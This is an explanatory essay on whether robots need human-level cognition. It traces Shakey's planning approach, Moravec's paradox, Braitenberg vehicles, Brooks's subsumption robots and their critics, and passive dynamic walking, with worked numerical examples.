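# Do Robots Need Human-Level Cognition? The Case for Simpler, Task-Adequate Intelligence

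## What the question asks

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors. Since the 1960s, researchers have disagreed about how much thinking a robot must do between sensing and acting. Some tried to make robots reason much as people do, by describing the situation, working out a plan and then carrying it out. Others, among them the roboticist Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pointed to animals such as insects, which walk, forage and find their way home with very small brains. They argued that a robot can do useful work with far less than human-level thought.

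Human-level cognition means the range of reasoning, planning, language and learning that an ordinary adult has. Task-adequate intelligence means only as much sensing, memory and computation as a given task requires in a given environment. Much of the dispute depends on which tasks and environments people have in mind.

### Clearing a table

Suppose a robot with one arm and a camera has to move the cups from a table to a tray. A crude program for this job has three rules: if the hand holds a cup, carry it to the tray and let go; if the hand is empty and a cup on the table is in view, reach for the nearest one; otherwise, stop. The program needs good information about where the cups are and how hard the fingers are squeezing, but it contains nothing about what cups are for or who drank from them.

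If the request changes to "clear the cups that people have finished with", the arm movements stay the same, but the job now draws on knowledge of human habits and perhaps on language. A half-full cup may belong to someone who has gone to answer the door, so a waiter would look for a coat on the chair, or ask. We therefore can't say whether clearing a table takes human-level cognition until we know which cups to clear, whose table it is and how many mistakes are tolerable.

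The three-line program is a controller, also called a policy, which is the rule that turns what a robot senses and remembers into its next action. In symbols, a = π(o, m), where a is the action, π is the rule, o is the current sensor readings and m is the robot's internal state, meaning whatever it retains from the past that can affect what it does next. The internal state can be anything from a single bit to a map of a building. If a pressure sensor in the fingers detects when the hand holds a cup, the three-line program needs no m. It is then a reactive controller, one that acts on current readings and keeps little or no memory. It doesn't need to remember its progress because the cups it still has to move are the ones still on the table.

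Suppose a jug hides a cup that the camera detected a moment ago. The reactive controller stops too early, but a controller that had stored the cup's position would carry on. That stored position would be a representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something in the world and that the controller uses as such. A timer that makes the arm pause after each grasp is also internal state, but it doesn't stand for anything on the table.

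Researchers often apply the word "representation" more loosely. Warutumo and wa Maina (2025), in *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System*, simulated a two-wheeled robot with sixteen distance sensors and a compass in an arena ten metres square. The robot changed its wheel speeds at random every five seconds. The researchers found patterns in the logged readings that matched features of the arena, and they call the space of readings the robot's internal representation. Under the stricter definition, such a pattern becomes a representation only once a controller uses it to choose a movement.

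A world model is a further step up. It lets a robot predict the result of each possible action, so the robot can compare reaching over the jug with reaching round it before moving its arm.

### Shakey, and planning before acting

Brooks opposed designs built around a world model, which he called the sense-model-plan-act framework in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). Sensors take in the scene, software builds a description of it, a planner uses that description to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the motors carry out the sequence. The best-known example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972.

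Shakey was a rack of electronics with a television camera and a range-finder on top. It had no arm, and a radio link connected it to a large computer elsewhere in the building. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, called the model of the world the heart of the software. The model consisted of statements in formal logic, such as at(robot, 6.2, 10), which gives the robot's position in feet, and doorstatus(d1, open). It also gave every object a radius so that the route-planner could treat the object as a circle.

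The planner, STRIPS, worked on those statements with rules for what each action would change. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, give a rule for moving toy block A from the top of block C to the top of block B. The rule applies if A is on C and nothing is on A or B. It deletes "A is on C" and "B is clear" from the model, and adds "A is on B" and "C is clear". By chaining such rules STRIPS could find a sequence whose predicted outcome matched the goal before a single wheel turned. (Shakey's builders, like Brooks, use "world model" for the statements alone. It takes the statements and the rules together to predict anything.)

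The 1969 version of Shakey executed its plans without checking whether they were working. *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a set of lecture notes, reports that almost every plan of any length failed at some point because wheels slipped and measurements were off. The 1971 version monitored each plan as it ran and replanned when something went wrong. For routine movements, such as going through a door, it used short tables of conditions and actions. The software found the first condition in the table that held, carried out the matching action, and went back to the top. The cup-clearing program above has the same form. Nilsson records that Shakey also had motor reflexes, which by default stopped it from moving while one of its whisker-like touch sensors was pressing against something. So the standard example of a planning robot already relied on fairly simple, quick rules to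 deal with the physical world.

Shakey also relied on its surroundings. Its builders put it in half a dozen rooms with large geometric blocks, which they painted red, grey and white so that the faces would contrast. They had first used black instead of red, but black reflected too little light for the range-finder. Pale walls and regular overhead lighting removed almost all shadows, and a dark strip at floor level marked where the walls began. Brooks argued that Shakey worked only because of this preparation, and that robots of its kind were still excruciatingly slow, even with the most powerful computers available. Most of the computing went into perception and building the world model, and comparatively little into planning. Brooks thought complete models of realistic scenes were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

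A road vehicle from the 1980s is a better example than Shakey of a project that failed at first because it relied on a detailed model the task didn't need. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for a vehicle that was to follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, and they produced, in Brooks's words, "ludicrously wrong results". Two teams then gave up the model, picked out the region of the camera image that was road, and steered to stay on it. Both succeeded. Following a road takes little planning, so the case isn't evidence against planning in general.

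Later evidence supports Shakey's defenders. The project produced A*, a method for finding shortest paths, and the Mars rover Curiosity uses a descendant of it to plan routes around obstacles in terrain it has only partly mapped. Kuipers and colleagues also report that three robots at Carnegie Mellon University, which Edward Feigenbaum counts among Shakey's grandchildren, had together driven 1,000 kilometres through ordinary university buildings by November 2014. Shakey itself probably drove less than one kilometre in total. Planning over a model did eventually work outside prepared rooms, though it took decades, and at least the rover's model was far from complete.

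### Hard for people, easy for machines

Almost everyone was surprised that computers needed more computation to see a few blocks than to plan what to do with them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, described this pattern in 1988, and it is now called Moravec's paradox. He observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recalls that in the early 1970s, programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot-control programs took hours to find and pick up some blocks on a table. By 1991, computers could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

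Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. Moravec's generalisation is based on the tasks researchers had happened to try by then, so it is an unreliable guide to what will be difficult next.

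The computation needed for vision complicates the case for simple robots. Moravec estimated that matching the edge and motion detection of one human retina would take a billion computations a second, which was then the power of a leading supercomputer. A cup-clearing robot may need almost no reasoning but still need a great deal of computation to find the handle of a cup. Evidence that a task requires less than human cognition is not automatically evidence that it requires little computation.

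### An ant and a lamp

A robot may be able to do something complicated without anything complicated inside it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a reason to think so in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He described an ant crossing a beach towards its nest. Its path is irregular and would be hard to describe, but the bends come from the dunes and pebbles. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon suggested, as an empirical hypothesis, that an automaton with an ant's size, senses and way of moving, and a few rules such as "climb a steep slope obliquely", might behave much like the ant. He noted that such a creature is easy to trap in long detours because it does not look ahead.

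Simon then replaced the ant with a human being and claimed the same thing, with two hedges. He restricted the claim to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and he counted a person's memory as part of the environment rather than the person. With the second hedge he concedes a lot, because what a waiter knows about coats, coffee and absent guests is in memory, and whoever builds the robot has to supply it. Simon's simple human is therefore a small mechanism attached to an enormous store of knowledge. His ant is still good support for simple robots in places where the surroundings guide behavior.

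Simon's artificial ant would be a biomimetic machine, which is one whose body or control copies a working principle found in an animal. Task-adequate machines, such as dishwashers, need not be biomimetic. Brooks was interested in animals but warned against copying them too closely, because evolution patches old systems together and many features of a nervous system may be leftovers.

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg extended the argument to extremely simple machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, a series of thought experiments. One of the simplest machines has two light sensors and two wheels, with each sensor wired to the wheel on the opposite side. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives that wheel.

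For example, suppose each sensor sits directly above a wheel, with 10 centimetres between left and right, and a lamp stands 40 centimetres ahead of their midpoint and 25 to the left. The squared distance to the lamp is 20² + 40² = 2,000 from the left sensor and 30² + 40² = 2,500 from the right. Light falls off with the square of the distance, so if each reading is 20,000 divided by the squared distance, the left sensor reads 10 and the right reads 8. The wires cross, so the left sensor drives the right wheel at 10 centimetres a second and the right sensor drives the left wheel at 8. The vehicle moves forward at the average of the two speeds, 9 centimetres a second, and turns left at (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, a second.

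At the start, the lamp is 32 degrees to the left of the vehicle's heading. After one second at those speeds, the angle is 26 degrees and the readings have risen to 14.3 and 11.5, so the vehicle now moves and turns faster. After another second, the angle is 18 degrees. The exact path is a circular arc with a radius of 45 centimetres, and it passes within three millimetres of the lamp. If the wires are uncrossed, the left wheel turns faster than the right, so the vehicle turns away from the lamp.

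An observer would say that the vehicle with crossed wiring wants the lamp, or is attacking it. Braitenberg used such words on purpose, calling the crossed wiring aggression and the straight wiring fear. But the vehicle has no internal state and no representation of the lamp. When the lamp is switched off, both sensor readings drop to zero and the wheels stop. The vehicle does not search for the lamp. Brooks thought an observer could legitimately speak of a machine's beliefs and goals even when the machine manipulates no symbols. That seems a fair way to describe behaviour, but it is an unreliable guide to what a builder must put inside the machine, as switching off the lamp shows. Around 1950 the neurobiologist William Grey Walter built real machines of this kind, wheeled "tortoises" that steered by light and returned to a hutch to recharge. Brooks ranks them with the vehicles in Braitenberg's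 first half-dozen chapters.

### Two claims, and how to test one of them

Arguments of this sort tend to run two claims together.

Claim A is that most robot tasks need much less than human cognition. Brooks supports it by remarking that most of what people do all day is routine activity in a fairly benign but changing world, with little problem-solving or planning. One objection is that people spend years learning these routines, so the lack of planning when they perform them proves little about what learning them required. "Most" is also ambiguous, since counting tasks, working hours or wages might each give a different answer.

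Claim B, which is about research strategy, is that the route to human-level intelligence starts with building simple embodied machines. Brooks argued that human intelligence grew out of precursors that other animals still share, and that studying these may show how higher thought could be organised. He also wrote that human-level intelligence is "too complex and little understood" to divide into the right pieces yet (quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, Jordanous's 2020 historical study of Brooks's paper of that name). Moravec also expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from the bottom up, through robots comparable to reptiles, then small mammals, then monkeys. But Moravec wanted the later machines to run detailed simulations of the world and eventually take on conventional reasoning programs, whereas Brooks thought adding a reasoning system on top of a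 reactive one was a way of postponing its limitations. People who accept claim B can therefore disagree about how the later machines should work.

Neither claim implies the other. Robots could clean millions of floors with reflexes while human-level intelligence arrives by a different route, which would make A true and B false. Housework could also turn out to require human judgement, even if the way to build a machine with that judgement is to start with insect-like machines. In that case A would be false and B true. Brooks's subsumption architecture, in which simple behaviours run in parallel and higher ones can override lower ones, has been used as evidence for both claims, but success at one robot task bears much more directly on A.

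Claim A can be tested task by task. Human-level cognition is unnecessary for a task if some machine without it can do the task in the same surroundings, with no more failures than the job allows. One such machine is enough to show this, but the failure of a simple machine shows little, because a better simple machine might succeed. The surroundings have to stay fixed because a builder could otherwise pass the test by making the task easier, for example by painting the blocks.

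Human-level cognition would not be enough on its own for a robot to do physical tasks. A flawless plan for clearing the table would have been useless to Shakey, which had no arm, and the chess programs that played at grandmaster level in 1991 could not reliably pick up a pawn. A robot can also move well but lack cognitive ability. Kuipers and colleagues include Feigenbaum's account of a humanoid robot that a Japanese company showed him in 1993, which walked without falling and climbed stairs but had no goal-directed behaviour.

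Another part of the question is whether human-level cognition is worth the resources it requires. If a large reasoning system and a three-line program both clear the table, the reasoning system uses more hardware and energy and takes longer to act. The short program requires human work that is easier to overlook, because somebody has to keep the tray in its programmed position and rewrite the program when wine glasses replace the cups. Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots to clean bathrooms and weed lawns with roughly the brain power of a reptile, but he also expected each job to need its own original software.

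## Brooks's layered control and the argument built on it

A robot that only clears cups can follow three rules in order, but one that also has to avoid people and find its way across a room needs a way to decide which task controls the motors. In Shakey, a central program made that decision using a single model of the world. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed doing without the central program.

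The sense-model-plan-act framework divides a robot's control system by function, and the robot can do nothing until every stage is in place. Brooks instead divided the system by behaviour, into pieces he called layers. The first layer ran from the sensors to the motors and kept the robot from touching things. Once it worked, he added a second layer on top and then began a third, without altering what was already there. A higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one by interfering with its messages, hence the name "subsumption architecture".

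### Allen's three layers

The first robot to run this system, Allen, was about 43 centimetres across and 76 high, with three wheels that steered together. Its ring of twelve sonars measured distances every second by timing echoes. A larger machine did most of the computing and exchanged messages with the robot by radio, so Allen was no more self-contained than Shakey.

The lowest layer, avoid, has two tactics. One module halts the robot if it is driving forward and something is directly ahead. Another treats every obstacle the sonars detect as a push on the robot, adds up the pushes, and passes the total on. If the total is large enough, the robot turns in that direction and drives away.

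The second layer, wander, picks a random heading every ten seconds or so. The third, explore, waits until the robot has been idle for a few seconds, looks for a distant place that seems reachable, and heads for it. Brooks planned to find these places with the cameras, but the vision program wasn't finished, so he used a sonar-based substitute.

Each layer is a network of small finite state machines. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its inputs. One example is the module that steers the robot while it wanders, which Brooks called Avoid even though it belongs to the wander layer. In its first state, it waits until it has both a push from the sonars and a heading. In the second, it adds the two and stores the sum. In the third, it checks whether the sum is large enough to act on. If so, it enters a fourth state, sends a command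 to the wheels, and goes back to waiting. None of the modules Brooks had written needed more than sixteen states.

The modules share no memory. They send each other short messages, such as an angle and a distance, and each input holds only the latest one. If a new message arrives before the module has read the old one, the old one is lost. Brooks says this happened quite often. It did little harm because a new set of sonar readings always arrived within about a second.

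Allen was almost purely reactive, but its explore layer kept a running total of the robot's movements since it had chosen a destination and compared this with the distance it had planned to travel. Under the strict definition, the total is a representation because it stands for how far the robot has come and the layer uses it to decide when to stop. Like other representations, it could be wrong. When the wheels slipped, the total became inaccurate and the robot could not detect the error.

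### Suppression and inhibition

Wires connect the modules, and a higher layer interferes by attaching an extra wire in one of two places.

An inhibiting wire ends at a module's output. When a signal arrives on the wire, it blocks that output for a fixed time, and any message the module sends through it during that time is lost. For example, the explore layer inhibits wandering to keep the robot in place while it looks around.

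A suppressing wire ends at a module's input. It also blocks the usual messages for a fixed time, but it replaces them with its own message, which the receiving module processes in the same way. When the wander layer has a heading to follow, its command suppresses the one the avoid layer would otherwise send to the wheels.

In the 1986 version, the designer had to set these times explicitly, and they were long. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which a single message holds a wire for two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. A higher layer then has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashes or responds too slowly, the lower layer gets the wire back when that time runs out.

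The robustness Brooks claimed for the design comes mainly from the lower layers' ability to keep working when a higher layer stops sending commands, so that kind of failure does little damage. The design protects much less well against a higher layer that promptly sends bad commands. The robot obeys them, and its only remaining protection is whatever lower reflexes that layer hasn't overridden, such as the halt reflex on Brooks's robot Allen.

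### One step, with numbers

Suppose the sonars detect a chair leg 0.5 metres straight ahead and a desk 1 metre to the left. Each obstacle pushes the robot away with strength 1/d², where d is its distance in metres. The chair leg pushes the robot back with strength 1/0.5² = 4, and the desk pushes it to the right with strength 1/1² = 1.

With only the avoid layer running, the total push is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1, and it points almost straight back and slightly to the right. The robot turns 166 degrees to the right and drives away.

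If the wander layer is now added and its random heading is straight ahead with strength 5, the sum is 5 − 4 = 1 forward and 1 to the right. The new command is therefore to turn 45 degrees to the right, and it suppresses the command to turn 166 degrees. If the distances are measured from the robot's centre, a straight line in the new direction passes 35 centimetres from the chair leg. The robot's radius is about 22 centimetres, so it clears the leg by about 14 centimetres.

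The result depends heavily on the strength of the heading. With strength 3, the sum is 1 back and 1 to the right, so the robot turns 135 degrees and retreats. If the only obstacle is a wall 0.5 metres ahead and the heading has strength 4, the heading and the repulsion from the wall cancel and the robot doesn't move. Brooks saw this happen when a faulty sonar reading made Allen choose a destination on the far side of a wall. The robot drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall. The explore layer then detected that the robot was idle and chose another destination, although no part of the system had identified the wall as the reason it stopped.

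Nobody calibrated the sonars or tuned the pushes carefully. The robot tended to overshoot a little, and the avoid layer then moved it back. Brooks reports that this layer's two tactics, halting and running away, let the robot cope with a wide range of formulas for the push.

### What Allen did, and Tom and Jerry

Allen spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. With the avoid layer alone, it found a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people working together could herd it through doorways. With the wander layer added, it set off again after a few seconds. With the explore layer added, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room and reached it even when it had to go around people who walked in front of it. It hit nothing, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly".

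This is the kind of evidence claim A needs for the task of moving about a cluttered room without bumping into anything. One robot, Allen, did it without anything like human cognition and without specially painted furniture. The comparison with Shakey is less one-sided than it looks, however, because Shakey also moved blocks to specified places, and Allen had no such assignment. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a history of robot control from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, credits subsumption with a "dramatic early success" specifically in collision-free navigation.

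Brooks planned eight levels of competence in his 1986 paper, but his robot Allen had only the first three, and the third lacked the planned vision. The other five were building maps and planning routes, noticing changes, reasoning about identifiable objects, carrying out plans that change the world, and revising those plans in light of how objects behave. Brooks also wanted robots that could survive for weeks or months without human help, whereas Allen ran for a few hours in a laboratory.

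Tom and Jerry were two identical toy cars built to test how little computation the architecture needed. Each had four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was within a set distance. The whole three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates, the basic components of digital circuits. The cars avoided obstacles, wandered, and chased moving objects. The chasing layer drove a car towards its target, and the halt reflex in the lowest layer stopped it from hitting the target. Together they made the car follow at a short distance, which no part of the program specified.

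### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert was meant to roam the laboratory's offices, find empty soda cans on people's desks, and carry them back to a collection point. In *MIT Mobile Robots*, Flynn and Brooks (1987) counted it among four working robots in November of that year, but "working" meant wandering, avoiding obstacles or following walls, and the can collecting was still only planned.

Herbert carried 24 slow eight-bit processors, an arm and 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles. A laser system measured depth at 8,192 points once a second, in a swath 60 degrees wide that reached about 3.7 metres ahead. Four of the processors could each spend about 30 instructions on each point, or roughly a million instructions a second in total for vision. That is about a thousandth of what Moravec thought it would take to match a human retina. Herbert could manage with this partly because it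 only had to pick out shapes that resembled soda cans.

The modules that produced the robot's behaviour did not send each other messages. Each one read the sensors and sent commands to a network that selected which commands reached the motors. After the can-finding module had lined the robot up with a can, the arm modules detected that the wheels had stopped turning and started to search with the arm. When the arm's own sensors found the can, the arm moved the hand until there was a finger on either side. A separate reflex closed the hand whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and a closed hand made the arm retract.

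The robot therefore had no expectations that events could contradict. If somebody put a can into its hand, the hand closed and the arm retracted, as if the robot had found the can itself. Brooks saw this opportunism as the great advantage of letting modules communicate through the world.

But the same state of the world can mean different things. If the wheels are at rest, there may be a can in front of the arm, or the robot may have stopped for a person. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had built a controller on Brooks's principles and run into this problem. Hartley also reported that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller. That is awkward for a method whose main advantage was supposed to be that finished layers never have to change. Brooks could add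 new layers without changing the existing ones, but Hartley's complaint is about what happens when a lower layer does change.

By 1990 the group could report that Jonathan Connell, who programmed Herbert, had demonstrated the parts of can retrieval: obstacle avoidance, wall following, real-time recognition of can-like objects, and fifteen behaviours that together made the arm find a can and pick it up. Gat calls Herbert impressive but very unreliable, and says there is no record that it ever completed a whole retrieval flawlessly.

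Collecting cans may not take more cognition than Herbert had. Gat describes Tooth, a robot 30 centimetres long, finished in the summer of 1989, with two small processors that had about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Tooth searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Tooth and an outdoor robot that used the same method together ran many dozens of trials without failing. Tooth's program also had layers, but the higher ones gave the lower ones advice instead of overriding their messages. Gat concedes that Herbert was much more ambitious, because it had to find its cans with a laser vision system. Even so, Tooth suggests that Herbert's trouble lay partly in how its layers interacted, and that a simple machine can fetch things if somebody picks the object and marks the destination with a lamp.

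### Genghis

Genghis is the robot that best suits the architecture. It weighed one kilogram and had six legs, twelve motors, twelve force sensors, six infrared sensors for detecting warm bodies, two whiskers and a tilt sensor.

The first layer made the robot stand up, and the second made it walk without sensing anything. The next layers used the force sensors to adjust to rough ground and to lift a leg over an obstacle. Another used the tilt sensor to turn off the rough-ground adjustment when it wasn't appropriate, and another used the whiskers to raise the feet before they hit something. Of the last two layers, one made the robot walk only when a person was present, and the other changed the backswing of the legs on one side so that the robot followed the person.

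Different parts of Genghis's network controlled the separate motors of a leg, and each motor carried out whatever messages arrived. The network kept no record of the robot's position and posture, or even those of a single leg. A conventional controller would keep such a record, use it to compute where the body should go next, and then work out what each leg had to do.

Brooks reports that Genghis walked over rough terrain and followed cooperative humans, and that each new ability was a pure addition to the network. Unlike Herbert, Genghis did what its designers wanted. Brooks believed that distributed control made it robust on rough ground. He doesn't report testing it against a centrally controlled robot with the same legs, so this remains a reasonable conjecture.

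Walking is also easier for this approach than fetching cans, because all the information for controlling a leg is available at the leg when it is needed. A robot that misplaces a foot can also try again on the next step.

### The arguments against a central model

Brooks drew a general lesson from these machines, most famously in *Intelligence without Representation*, which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991 (Jordanous's history of the paper has the same title). The paper includes a parable in which a time machine takes a group of researchers from the 1890s, when artificial flight is the fashionable problem, to the 1980s. They spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747, then return home and try to copy what they saw. They make good progress on reclining seats and double-paned windows.

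Brooks thought AI researchers had made the same mistake with the mind. They had copied deliberate reasoning, which people can observe in themselves, and neglected whatever keeps an animal going from one moment to the next. The story is a fair warning about introspection, but it doesn't establish that reasoning is the seats and sensing the engine, because the travellers in it can't tell which is which. Someone who thought reasoning was the engine could tell the same story about people who build robot insects.

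His argument about abstraction is better. In a classic test problem, a monkey has to push a box under some hanging bananas and climb on it to reach them. The program receives a few statements about where the box and the bananas are and what is above what, and it finds the right sequence of actions. But whoever wrote the statements had already decided that the box's position mattered and its colour didn't. Brooks pointed out that the program would need a quite different description if the question were whether the bananas were rotten. He thought researchers deceived themselves by counting the part that a program could do as intelligence and treating the rest as somebody else's problem. The researchers did the abstracting, which left "little for the AI programs to do but search", a line quoted in Jordanous's *Intelligence without Representation*.

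Brooks's own robots did not do their abstracting either. Connell decided which shapes in Herbert's depth image were worth reaching for, just as whoever wrote the monkey problem decided that boxes matter. But unlike someone writing a program that starts with the word "banana", Connell also had to specify how to get from laser readings to a can. If he got it wrong, the robot would visibly reach for the wrong thing.

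The best-known argument is the slogan "the world is its own best model". A stored description leaves things out and goes out of date, whereas the room itself is complete and always current. A robot that senses the room in the right way, and often enough, may not need the description. This works for Allen's obstacles and Genghis's footholds. It fails for anything the sensors can't detect at the moment of acting, such as the cup behind the jug, and sometimes even for things in plain view. Gat points out that a smooth wall can reflect sonar away like a mirror, so the wall doesn't show up in the readings, and a robot that remembered it from a moment ago would do better than one that relied on sensing it again.

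Brooks also argued that a robot without a central model copes better with bad sensors, since a faulty reading affects only the modules that use it. One of his examples is a program that followed moving objects by camera using two unreliable routines. One tracked a blob in the image and often lost it, and the other detected motion but was noisy, especially when the robot itself was moving. By switching between them whenever one failed, the robot reliably followed a black trash can on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor and a pink plastic flamingo, among other things. The program contained no representation of an object. Still, in 1990 Brooks listed as an unsolved problem what to do when a robot must combine several sources of information into one estimate.

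### The argument from evolution

Brooks's last argument is based on the timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, insects 450 million and mammals 250 million. Humans in roughly their present form arrived 2.5 million years ago, agriculture 19,000 and writing less than 5,000. For nearly all of this time, life evolved without the ability to reason, and then language and expert knowledge developed quickly. Brooks concludes that reasoning must be "rather simple" once an animal can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive and reproduce, and that moving and sensing are the hard part.

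The inference assumes that the time a trait took to appear reflects how difficult it was to evolve, but it may not. Evolution doesn't solve problems one after another, so a trait can be late because nothing favoured it earlier, or because it depended on something else, such as oxygen in the air or a body large enough to carry a big brain.

The dates don't fit the conclusion well either. About 2.95 of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish. Most of that time went to the evolution of single cells and photosynthesis, so if time measures difficulty, the hard part was chemistry. Insects appeared only 100 million years after fish, but the first humans came almost 450 million years after insects. Somebody who already had a robot as capable as an insect could conclude from the same dates that most of the work was still ahead.

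Another possible measure of a problem's difficulty is how often a solution has evolved. Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, and powered flight at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. As far as anyone knows, human-like language has evolved only once. By that measure, language looks like the hard part. A single case is weak evidence, but Brooks's argument from the evolutionary timeline also rests on one.

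Brooks considers the rival view that evolution sped up because it had arrived at symbols, so researchers can skip the slow part and start with symbols. He replies that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than his own because nobody had properly connected their symbols to sensors and motors. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from robots rather than evolution. The evidence for starting with movement and sensing came from his robots Allen and Genghis, and the evolutionary timeline adds little to it. Moravec's evolutionary explanation of his paradox is more careful because it doesn't require reasoning to be simple.

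### What Brooks claimed

Brooks's position on internal representations changed over the years, and it was narrower than the view summaries often credit to him, that robots need none at all. In *A Mobile Robot Project*, written before subsumption, Brooks (1985) planned a robot that would build maps of how places relate to one another and explicitly model every uncertainty. In 1986 he still called map making "of crucial importance". In 1987 he wrote that representation was "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system, a strong claim that still leaves room for representation in the other parts.

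Critics took Brooks to be rejecting representation of any kind, but in 1991 he called that criticism invalid. He rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional schemes in which a central store holds symbols that correspond one to one with things in the world. He accepted that a robot could have "representations which are partial models of the world", and his group had by then built one that did. Toto, which had twelve sonars and a compass, followed walls and corridors and recognised them as landmarks. It stored each new landmark in a small group of state machines, which formed links to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. When somebody pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from that place along the links and indicated which way to go next from wherever the robot was. Together, the linked groups formed a map by any ordinary standard, though no central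 program read it.

So the dispute was more about what a robot should store, and which of its parts should have access to it, than whether it should store anything. Philosophers and cognitive scientists took the argument further. Kirsh (1991), for example, granted in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but held that perception, learning and control all need representations somewhere.

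Brooks also insisted on two conditions for studying intelligence. A robot should be situated, meaning that it responds to its surroundings as they are now, and embodied, meaning that it has a body and senses the results of its own actions. His example of a system that is situated but not embodied is an airline reservation system, which responds to a stream of requests but has no body. An industrial robot that sprays paint is embodied but not situated, because it repeats the same movements whatever is in front of it.

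Brooks did not intend to stop at insect-like machines. His 1986 levels of competence went up to reasoning, and the 1990 paper says that people in his camp do claim they will eventually solve "the whole problem". In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) announced a project to understand human cognition by building a robot with vision, hearing and hands. Citing Brooks to show that human-level cognition is a pointless goal for robotics therefore misreads him. His insect-like machines were meant to be the first stage of claim B, the research strategy. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, disputed that claim but not the other. He argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that programs acting in real software, such as operating systems and databases, would be a cheaper way to study complete agents. His argument could be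 correct without changing the fact that Allen could cross a room.

Brooks admitted that nothing guarantees useful behaviour will emerge when simple modules interact. He said that his approach and the traditional one both relied on hope. Traditional researchers hoped the sophisticated reasoning they had achieved in impoverished settings would carry over to the real world, while he hoped the method he had used for simple real-world tasks would extend to sophisticated ones.

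When people objected that some change to the environment would make his robots do the wrong thing, Brooks accused them of "puzzlitis", his word for the habit of testing systems on obscure cases. He argued that such cases rarely arise, and that handling them makes a robot more complicated and therefore less reliable at everything else. This seems right for a robot that wanders around a laboratory. For a robot that carries medicines around a hospital, failing on one obscure case a month may be too often, and a case that is obscure in one building may be common in another.

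### The forecast of 1987

*Intelligence without Representation* reports that the most layers anyone had run was three on a physical robot and six in simulation. Herbert was going to need about fourteen. Brooks hoped to reach insect-level intelligence within two years.

Brooks didn't say exactly what would count. By 1990 the group had a robot that walked over rough ground and followed warm bodies, and another that could return to places on its map. An ant does both, and also finds food, carries it home and deals with other ants. Brooks then listed four problems that researchers had to tackle soon, which suggest where the difficulty was: how to combine sensor information, how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate (roughly the number Herbert had needed), how to automate the design of the behaviours, and how to automate the design of the connections between them. Tom and Jerry's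 program needed only 256 gates, but the group had compiled it by hand.

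## Bodies that do part of the controller's work

To walk, Genghis needed a stream of commands to its twelve motors. Some machines need far fewer commands because their legs can swing in a useful way without any. A pendulum swings back without a motor, and a stretched spring shortens without a sensor to measure the stretch. Designers can choose the lengths, masses and springs of a body so that such movements add up to a walk. Researchers call this embodied intelligence or morphological computation, after "morphology", the shape and build of a body.

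A robot's movement depends on both its controller, a = π(o, m), and physics, s′ = f(s, a), where s is the state of the body (the positions and speeds of its parts), a is the action and s′ is the state a moment later. An engineer can change π by rewriting the program, or f by rebuilding the body. If f by itself brings the body back to the desired motion after a disturbance, π has less to correct, and in the extreme case the machine needs no controller.

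### A wheel without a rim

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope powered only by gravity. McGeer starts his explanation with a rimless wagon wheel that rolls from spoke to spoke. The wheel loses some speed each time a spoke hits the ground, so on level ground it soon stops. On a slope, it also gains energy because each step takes it lower.

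At each landing, the wheel keeps a fraction η of its speed, where η = 1 − (1 − cos 2α)/(1 + r²). The angle between neighbouring spokes is 2α, and r measures how far the wheel's mass lies from the hub, as a fraction of the spoke's length. If α is 0.3 radians, which is typical of human walking, and r is 0.5, then η is 0.86. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the wheel keeps 74 percent of it.

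Let G be the energy the wheel gains from the slope at each step, and E its kinetic energy just after a landing. After the next landing, its kinetic energy is E′ = 0.74(E + G). The wheel rolls steadily when E is 2.85G, because 0.74 × 3.85 = 2.85. If a push raises E to 4G, it falls to 3.7G, 3.48G and 3.31G over the next three landings. A faster wheel loses more energy at each landing but gains the same amount from the slope, so the extra speed dies away.

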